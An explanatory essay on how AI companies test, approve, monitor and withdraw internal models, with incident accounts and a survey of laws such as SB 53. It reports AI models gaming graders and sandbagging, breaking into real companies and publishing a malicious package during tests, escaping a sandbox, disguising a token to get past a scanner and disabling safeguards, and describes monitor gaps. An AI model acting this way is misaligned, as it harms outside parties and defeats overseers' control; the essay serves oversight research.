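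Anthropic called this check "lightweight", and it depended heavily on what the model wrote in its visible reasoning. Anthropic assumed that a sandbagging model would probably mention its plan at least once, though not necessarily every time. thezvi objected that this might stop being true exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

The size of the sample matters too. Even if all 1,000 transcripts were clean, up to about 0.3% of such transcripts could contain visible sandbagging. If the four versions contributed equally, only 250 transcripts came from the final snapshot, and the limit for that snapshot would be:

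3/250 = 1.2%

Even a 1% rate of sandbagging could matter, because the sandbagging could be concentrated in the few tests used to decide whether a model is dangerous. Neither limit applies to sandbagging that can't be detected in the text.

Some evidence suggests that models would find it hard to hide such a plan. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a 2026 study in which OpenAI and several universities gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks with extra instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. Opus 4.8 later had one of the lowest scores among Anthropic's models on a similar measure. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to leave out a secret plan.

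Mythos Preview's training had already shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out some of its processing. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 4.8's training, it found the model writing about satisfying graders in unintended ways in around 0.1% of episodes. A preliminary study of the model's internal activity found signs that it was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader in around 0.5%. Anthropic warned that the higher figure depended on how researchers worded their instructions and included some harmless cases. The two rates are therefore not strictly comparable, but the gap between them also suggests that some processing goes unwritten.

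A stronger check is to train a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test, rewarding correct answers. If the score rises sharply, the first score was too low, either because the model was sandbagging or because the testers had not found the right way to use it. If the score barely changes, the model probably lacks the ability. Training takes longer than reading transcripts and may not fit into a one-day review, but the company can prepare the tasks before the new checkpoint is ready.

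### Retraining until the tests pass

Companies run the same tests on many checkpoints of a model during training and use the results to decide what to change. If they keep making changes until the model does well, any checkpoint they hand over will have passed most of the tests. A pass is then weaker evidence of safety, because the company has selected the checkpoint for passing. A model would also pass if it had learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or if it recognised the tests and behaved well in order to be released.

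Suppose that a company carries out 100 training runs. In 20 of them, every checkpoint has a hidden fault, and in the other 80 every checkpoint is sound. Sound checkpoints always pass the test, while faulty ones pass 10% of the time by luck. If the company tests one checkpoint from each run, 80 sound ones and 2 faulty ones pass, so the share of passing models with the fault is:

2/82 = 2.4%

Now suppose that the company makes a small change after each failure and tries again, up to ten times in all, without removing the fault. The chance that a faulty run eventually produces a pass is:

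1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

About 13 of the 20 faulty runs now get through, and the share of passing models with the fault becomes:

13/93 = 14%

The test is unchanged, but a run that passes is now nearly six times as likely to have the fault. If the company trains directly on the test, all 20 faulty runs may pass it. Then 20% of passing runs would have the fault, the same share as if nobody had run the test.

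The example is pessimistic because it assumes that retraining never removes the fault. Retraining often will, and a company should try to fix any problem it finds. But a reviewer who sees only the final pass cannot tell whether the fault was fixed or a faulty checkpoint passed by luck on the tenth attempt. In the example, sound checkpoints always pass, so a single earlier failure would reveal the fault. Real tests are less clear-cut, but a reviewer should still ask how many attempts came before the pass and what changed between them, which takes little effort.

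The best reply is that companies do not rely on one fixed set of tests. They can keep some tests from the people who train the model and run them only at the end. Staff who worked on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 said that they had not retrained it very hard against their alignment tests. If training had drawn heavily on one test, they gave more weight to others. They also relied a lot on improvised attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which nobody could have trained against. But they had not kept training and testing strictly separate, and one of them accepted that retraining until the best testers found nothing would eventually cause the same problem.

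Held-out tests also stop being held out once the company starts fixing the failures they reveal. They may not help much against evaluation awareness either, because a model can learn to recognise tests in general without having seen a particular one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo tested their anti-scheming training in more than 180 environments, well beyond those used in training. The models did far better, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to settings where a model had no reason to suspect a test.

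Tests that adapt to the model stay useful longer than fixed ones. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns some of these discoveries into fixed tests, so it has to keep searching for new misbehavior.

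Evidence from real use is probably the best safeguard, since developers have less control over what it will contain. For example, the faults in OpenAI's long-running internal model came to light only when people used it for work. But OpenAI points out that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures can take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. For a first handover, the best available evidence comes from the previous model, which the company has just changed.

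Redwood Research is unsure whether current techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now. A company that wants to rely on a pass should therefore test its assessment on models with known faults and report how many it catches. If it catches only half of them, a pass should offer little reassurance, even if the model passed on the first attempt.

### Too little time

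In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to examine OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but that some had only days to examine o3. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation helps with short exercises, which a company can run in bulk, but it does little to shorten work that has to happen in sequence. If a test session lasts a day and testers need another day to study the result and design the next one, they can complete only three rounds in six days, no matter how many computers they have. Newer models have also produced some of their most surprising failures in long sessions, so reviews probably need more time than they used to.

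Companies still disclose little about testing times, and the known figures for 2026 are hard to compare. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was the start of weeks of testing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months under an agreement signed in November, with access to unreleased models, training checkpoints and training records. Apollo is examining OpenAI's training and safeguards in general, so a particular checkpoint will not necessarily wait four months.

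It would help if companies reported the time between testers' first access and the decision, the number of testers, and the length of their longest session. "Two weeks of testing" could mean two weeks with a stable checkpoint or with a new version every other day.

### Testing a different checkpoint

The Financial Times also reported that companies often tested earlier checkpoints rather than the final models. OpenAI said that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the ones it released. This may well be true when the remaining changes are small, but the company needs evidence for it, because a little further training can undo earlier safety work. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI and Apollo trained a model against scheming and then trained it further for performance alone, deceptive actions became more common again and the model referred to its safety rules less often.

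Later training can also improve behaviour, in which case a test on an early checkpoint makes the model look worse than it is. In the Opus 4.8 system card, the 0.5% figure for exploiting graders was an average over post-training, and Anthropic was not sure how well it described the final model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the card, and one recommendation in the review was to confirm that a claim about late training applied to the version being released.

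A review can also mislead if it relies on results from another model. Anthropic published no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have been right to give these results little weight, since Opus 4.8 was weaker on most other measures. But relying on the earlier report would be fully justified only if Opus 4.8 were no more capable at anything dangerous, which a comparison of overall capability does not show.

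Written assessments also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi thought that gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

Repeating every test on every version would be too slow. A company could run the full set on one checkpoint and then repeat a smaller set on the exact version it plans to hand over, with the tools and instructions the recipients will use. The smaller set should include the tests whose results are most likely to change, such as those on deception and on exceeding permissions. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier results no longer apply and the company should repeat the full review.

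### Weak measures

A company can test the right checkpoint for long enough and still measure the wrong thing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published advice on this problem on 13 November 2026, and quotes its central warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

Refusal rates, for example, can mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals but fail people who need help. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. Refusal rates are also less useful for internal handovers, because an engineer's request is usually harmless and the danger lies in what the agent does to fulfil it. The tests in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6.2 fit this case better, because they cover getting round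 restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, exceeding permissions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.

Small choices in a test's design can also change its result. Ryan reports that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the testers arrange the answers. Single-message tests miss the gradual escalation that people use in practice, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly to the fifth.

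The Opus 4.8 system card shows how much repetition matters. In tests where the model operated a computer, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for each would be:

1 − 0.43^(1/200) ≈ 0.4%

A test that allowed only one attempt could therefore have made the model look very secure. Anthropic reported this weakness, but the model's overall prompt injection results raised no major concern, so a reviewer who read only those could have missed it. An engineer who plans to let the model operate a computer needs the specific figure.

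The review in the same card relied heavily on related models as judges. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored how well the successor followed Anthropic's written principles. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 was also one of the two investigators in the behavioural audit. Anthropic checked whether its judge gave higher scores when told that the work came from a Claude model. This is a useful test for favouritism, but it can't detect errors that the judge shares with the model it is judging. AISI and another outside group ran their own tests, which helps, but those tests covered much less. Checking AI graders against human experts, as Anthropic advised in November, would address the problem more directly, especially if the experts also read sessions that the grader had passed.

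Anthropic also recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, which matters most when a company claims that a model is safer than its predecessor. Suppose that the old model fails 12 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 9. This looks like a 25% improvement. But for rare, independent failures, the standard error of the difference is about the square root of the total number of failures:

√(12 + 9) ≈ 4.6

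Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3, so reviewers should treat the two models as equally prone to failure on this test.

Finally, the pass mark can change. Before the Opus 4.8 assessment, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold was whether a model could help people make and use such weapons, and the new one is whether it could stand in for experts of whom there are only a few in the world. The new threshold seems considerably harder to reach, though Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The new definition may be better, since almost any knowledgeable model gives some help. But the finding that Opus 4.8 did not cross the new threshold doesn't show whether it would have crossed the old one, so a company that changes a threshold should report the result under both.

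## How an approval is enforced, limited and withdrawn

A review decision does not by itself stop anyone from running the model. An engineer might start a job with last week's settings, or connect a tool that the reviewers never considered. To enforce the decision, the company has to make the software that runs the model block any use outside the approval.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system of this kind, called Control Room, for its research jobs. These include reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. Raj describes the steps:

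1. If the model acts as an agent, the team links the job to its approved safety case.
2. When the job starts, its code asks Control Room for a unique identifier.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
5. To stop the job, someone sends Control Room an instruction with the identifier, and the engine refuses the job's later requests.

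OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its research code changes often and differs from team to team. A stop button in that code would have to work in every version, whereas all model output passes through a few shared engines. The engine check also helps against a model that has tampered with its own job, since the model still needs the engine to produce more output. The model might bypass the check by using another job's identifier, so Control Room would need a way to tell which job a request really comes from.

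A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent authorisations that helps the system handle the number of requests. The company says it is working to eliminate the delay. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time, and 1,000 such agents could take 7,000.

If Control Room itself stops working, the engines refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed. If jobs could continue unchecked instead, a model or a careless employee could benefit from an outage. But with failing closed, if the service were down 0.1% of the time, OpenAI's research would lose about nine hours of model output a year. That seems acceptable, provided that staff who are tired of outages can't switch off the check.

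CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that a job's own process may keep running after it loses authorisation, although it receives no more output from the model. A program the model has already launched could therefore presumably keep copying files. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has not disclosed independent performance results, how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second limit is therefore OpenAI's own claim. Outsiders could test it with fairly little effort by starting harmless jobs, ordering stops at random moments and timing the last output, including when the system is overloaded.

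A bigger uncertainty is whether a job's identifier would remain valid if a team changed the job after approval, for example by adding internet access halfway through. Control Room checks whether a job has permission to run, but neither Raj nor CIOL mentions a check that it stays within its safety case. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, while the systems that serve customers have their own way to take a model down. It is unclear which would apply when engineers start using an unreleased model in their everyday tools.

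### Checking that it is the same model

A recipient also needs to know that the model they received is the one the reviewers tested. A training run produces many checkpoints, often with similar names, and someone who loads the wrong one may not notice.

The usual way to check a file is with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's entire contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. Reviewers can record the hash of each weight file when they test the model, and the recipient can compute it again before loading the files. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that a different file happens to give the same code is:

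1/2^256 ≈ 10^−77

A matching hash shows that the files are the same but not that anyone approved them. To show approval, the reviewers can sign the list of hashes with a private cryptographic key, and the company's servers can refuse to load any model without a valid signature. The reviewers have to keep the key to themselves, because a training team that held it could approve its own model.

Tying an approval to hashes of the model's weights works less well once the company prepares the model for everyday use. Developers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes every hash. The reviewers would have to sign the converted version too, ideally after repeating some of their tests. Most outside evaluators never receive the weights, so they cannot compute a hash and have to trust the company about which version they are testing. They can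 send the same questions at the start and end of their work and look for unexpected changes in the answers, but this would probably miss a small update.

Hashing the weights also doesn't confirm that the safeguards are in place. On the platform where Anthropic's contractors worked without weapons filters, every weight file could have matched its hash. The signed record therefore needs to include the configuration: the system prompt, filter versions, permitted tools and network rules. The recipient should still test the live system by sending a harmless request designed to trip a filter, which takes seconds, and checking that the system blocked and logged it.

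It is unclear how many laboratories do any of this. The rules for evaluators in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) require a check of the test environment's configuration before every evaluation, but they do not mention checking the weights. The press accounts of Control Room do not mention hashes or signatures either. Companies may use both as routine engineering without writing about it.

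### Eleven months without filters

The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms had existed since the company first deployed models with weapons filters. The outside vendors that hired the contractors provided little further protection. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

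To check whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62, but an attacker could best have hidden misuse by making it look like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 10% of them, about 38, could still contain misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It also said that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

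Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the filters were still off, and did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A test request sent through each route to the model would probably have revealed the gap within minutes. Separate switches for blocking and logging would also have helped, because logging could have continued with blocking turned off.

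In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, which suggests that it could withdraw access quickly once it knew.

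### Outside test environments

A company that hands a model to outside evaluators also relies on the environment in which they run it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners.

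The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models had their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have.

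In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued.

Mythos 5 found fictional instructions telling new developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The PyPI account required an email address, and the model even tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could get one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Cutting off the model's output would not have stopped the package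 from running on other people's machines.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot show that newer models behave better.

The earliest incident dates to April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, identified all three incidents the next, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every possible path to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, could have revealed the problem much sooner.

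thezvi described the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review as cases of open internet access, but Anthropic's own post describes them as runs in which Claude could have obtained access. The distinction affects how common the failure was. A later letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, periods and types of evaluation the figure covers, or whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents.

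By 31 August, Anthropic had changed how it ran such tests. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For its internal evaluations, it built a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its surroundings, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

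- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox without internet access, connected only to the model's API. Keep the API keys outside the sandbox.
- Before the evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Check that each task has a solution, because models often look for other routes when a target is offline.
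- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The instruction not to use the internet still applies even if someone leaves a connection open. If the models had received it in April, they would have had less reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation.

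These rules address the incidents at Irregular well, but an environment can match its specification and still be dangerous. In a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic says only that it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop such actions.

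In July, Anthropic thought the Irregular incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. The August explanation is more convincing, especially for Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company. An evaluator therefore needs both a sealed sandbox and information about the model's behaviour.

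### Limited approval

Reviewers often have enough evidence to allow some uses of a model but not others. A limited approval might let 20 named people use the model for two weeks, with permission to read code but not merge it, and with a monitor on every session. Each condition needs a technical control, such as an access list, an expiring credential or a block on certain tools, because otherwise use can expand without anyone deciding that it should.

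Anthropic gave its unreleased Model 2 limited approval, first deploying it internally in places with better controls, according to thezvi. The earlier review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among the people involved, and much or all of its evidence came from older checkpoints. Limited approval makes more sense than full approval when the evidence is that thin, though thezvi questioned whether the main review should come so late.

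Close monitoring would be expensive across a whole company, but it is affordable for a pilot of 20 people because there is less model use to monitor. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

Anthropic's wider system shows what a pilot should improve on. One of its monitors covers the output of most internal users when a model reasons at length. It reads all such output from the most common agent tools, but only a 5% sample of tool-using output from elsewhere. If a model took ten harmful actions in the sampled part, and each had an independent 5% chance of selection, the monitor would see at least one with probability:

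1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Other monitors would add to this, but they also rely partly on samples, and people then read only about 50 of the most concerning sessions a week. The system also has some simple weaknesses that would let a model disable the monitoring. Anthropic's models did not mention them when asked to guess, but a new model may be better at finding them, so a company should fix such weaknesses before giving the model to a pilot group.

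### How OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model

The fullest public account of a limited approval that led to withdrawal comes from OpenAI's experience in 2026 with a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

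In one evaluation, the model tried to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked people to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its method on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, and the method was useful, but the case shows that withdrawal can stop a model from posting again without undoing what it has already published.

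In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and tried to get them from the evaluation system. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A control that approved each step separately could have missed their combined effect.

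After incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, which helped the model stay aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole course of a session and can pause it, and gave users better tools to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI ran its replay test of the new safeguards before restoring access. The misses it rated as low in severity included the attempted logins to other employees' computing resources and two other cases. In one, the model started another coding session with a setting that turns off approval requests and sandboxing, although it didn't need the setting. In the other, after several processes had frozen, the model ran a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it took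 effect. OpenAI's rating may be right, but a failed attempt is better evidence about the model than about the safeguards, so reviewers should also consider what would have happened if the attempt had succeeded.

OpenAI then restored limited access. It doesn't give dates for the pause or the return, but by 20 July the model had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards. That day, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which had come from unmonitored evaluations. Safe use by a monitored group of staff was therefore poor evidence of what models would do elsewhere in the company.

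In the restored system, when the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This keeps interruptions short, but a user who wants the task finished is a poor judge of doubtful cases. For serious alerts, someone outside the user's team should decide whether the model continues.

A company can also withdraw a model by going back to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that had not learned this behaviour and changed the training tasks. It could do this because it still had a suitable checkpoint and noticed the problem within days. The decision would have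 been much harder months later, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

### Who can stop a run

A company can detect a problem and still be slow to stop it if it hasn't settled who will act, as happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot from its sandbox. A person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and OpenAI's staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

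The staff seem to have expected the system to automatically stop a dangerous run. When it didn't, they could have concluded that the stop had failed or that the run was safe enough to continue. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 1,800 actions in 2.5 hours.

OpenAI said in August that a likely violation of a critical security boundary would trigger an alert to its safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were "expected to pause the activity". If the September alert fell under this rule, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. The rule made several teams responsible at once, so each could have waited for another to act.

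It would be safer to name one person on each shift who can stop any run without asking permission. The company should also decide in advance how sure that person needs to be. If a false alarm costs $50,000 in lost work and a real incident costs $10 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above:

$50,000 / $10 million = 0.5%

These figures are invented, but they suggest that the person on duty should often stop a run that is probably harmless. Few people will do that if their colleagues blame them for every false alarm.

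Control Room should make stopping a job much quicker and more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the job's own code. But the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction. If staff spend 30 minutes deciding whether to send it, those 35 seconds are about 2% of the total delay. Letting the monitor stop the job automatically would avoid this wait but cause more false alarms.

Restarting a run should require more evidence than stopping it, and someone outside the team that wants it restarted should decide. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restored code execution through a more limited route, then checked each research job before letting it resume. It also gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to more secure environments, so the researchers best able to fix the problem did not wait longest.

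## What the law and outside reviewers check

The company that built a new model employs nearly everyone who tests it, approves its handover and stops it when something goes wrong. In 2026, outsiders gained more ways to check that work. California began requiring reports on internal use, other governments adopted their own rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent researchers access to some of their internal records.

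### A plan without a minimum standard

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

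A company must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about it. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework itself. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for two weeks before staff use it, but hands one over after ten days. Another promises only that its head of research will consider whether tests are needed, and hands over an untested model on the first day, after the head of research has considered it. Only the first company has broken the law. Because the law holds companies to their own promises rather than to a common minimum standard, it gives them a reason to promise little.

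*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Even if he is right, a law that lets a company choose its own obligations can do little about a handover the company didn't mention.

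SB 53 comes closest to requiring a pre-handover review in its rule that a company's framework must describe how the company reviews its protections as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The review should therefore not come months after the decision. However, the law does not define "extensively". A pilot with 20 engineers would probably not qualify, and daily use by the whole company surely would. OpenAI's July hacking tests are harder to classify, because they involved few employees but tens of thousands of agents. A company could define the term in its framework by a number of users or agents, and would then have to keep to that definition.

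Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Contracted raters and outside red-teamers do that work, so giving access to the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms may not have counted as deployment. It is also unclear whether their work would count as extensive internal use.

### Reports, incidents and penalties

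SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If handovers are spread evenly over a 90-day reporting period, officials will learn of each one 45 days later on average. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so officials could easily have learned about the model from the news before they received a summary.

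Developers must report critical safety incidents sooner. They normally have 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But most of the law's definition concerns incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether it met the definition.

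New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text on internal use is substantially the same as California's, according to Delaney and colleagues, so it has the same weakness. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and has higher fines for repeated violations.

Illinois' SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether the first company in the example tested its model for two weeks. SB 53 leaves that check to the company and the state's lawyers. But an auditor who only compared a company's practice with its own plan would have to pass the second company too.

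The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify whether this applies to internal use. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is clearer because it defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories must protect against insiders and against models that sabotage the company or copy themselves outside it. This requirement is closer to a real standard because companies must provide the protection, not just describe their approach.

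Before releasing a model in the EU, signatories to the Code must tell the European AI Office how they have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. That information arrives too late to affect the first internal handover. The Code also expects signatories to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, which can include a change in user access. A company that chose this trigger would have something close to the handover rule that SB 53 lacks.

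| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decision to deploy or use extensively internally; reports about every three months | Substantially the same | Release in the EU; evaluation points the developer chooses |
| Duty | Publish and follow a plan; summarise internal-use risks | Substantially the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report past and expected use |
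| Who sees the result | Public sees the plan; Office of Emergency Services sees the summaries | Public sees the plan; an office in the Department of Financial Services sees the summaries | European AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What a report on internal use should contain

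These rules largely let companies choose what to report. Delaney and colleagues propose that whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a report arguing that the model is safe to use. They organise the evidence around two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an insider who misuses or steals the model. For each threat, they consider means, motive and opportunity.

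A misbehaving model's means include its skill at research and software engineering and its ability to reason covertly. Evidence about motive comes from honeypots (staged temptations to misbehave), cases of cheating on training tasks, interpretability results and logs of bad behaviour. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it. For insiders, the company would report how much more the model helps with an attack than public models do, how it vets staff, and how many people have each level of access. Delaney and colleagues would put the information about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public version could show a thief where the defences are weak.

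*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The questions apply to any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. Some of the answers would be very useful to know, such as what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long agents run without human direction, and which uses the company prohibits.

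None of the 15 example questions covers when staff first got the model or which tests were complete by then. A company could add both details with little effort, and regulators could then tell whether its review came before the handover.

Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure has drawbacks. If a company reports how much computing power it devotes to internal models, competitors may learn its research strategy or discover a new training run long before the model is released. They may speed up their own automated research in response. Details about usage could reveal a company's methods or give rivals ideas, and details about safeguards could help attackers or misaligned models evade them. Regular benchmarking takes work, and some of the benchmarks may soon be too easy to be informative.

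Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Companies could update benchmark results after each major internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. This seems practical, since Anthropic has already published an estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. But Charnock and colleagues accept that no format can fully protect a company's reputation if its practices are alarming. Companies with alarming practices have the strongest reason to keep their answers vague, so their voluntary reports will probably be the least informative, even though those reports matter most.

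### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed parts of more than one edition of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the February edition, METR questioned survey evidence because its own research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the risk from AI that can't yet automate all research but greatly speeds it up.

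The timing limited this review. METR wrote one version of it about the report as it stood on 27 April and another that anticipated Anthropic's changes. Both the report and the review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by 27 April Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months.

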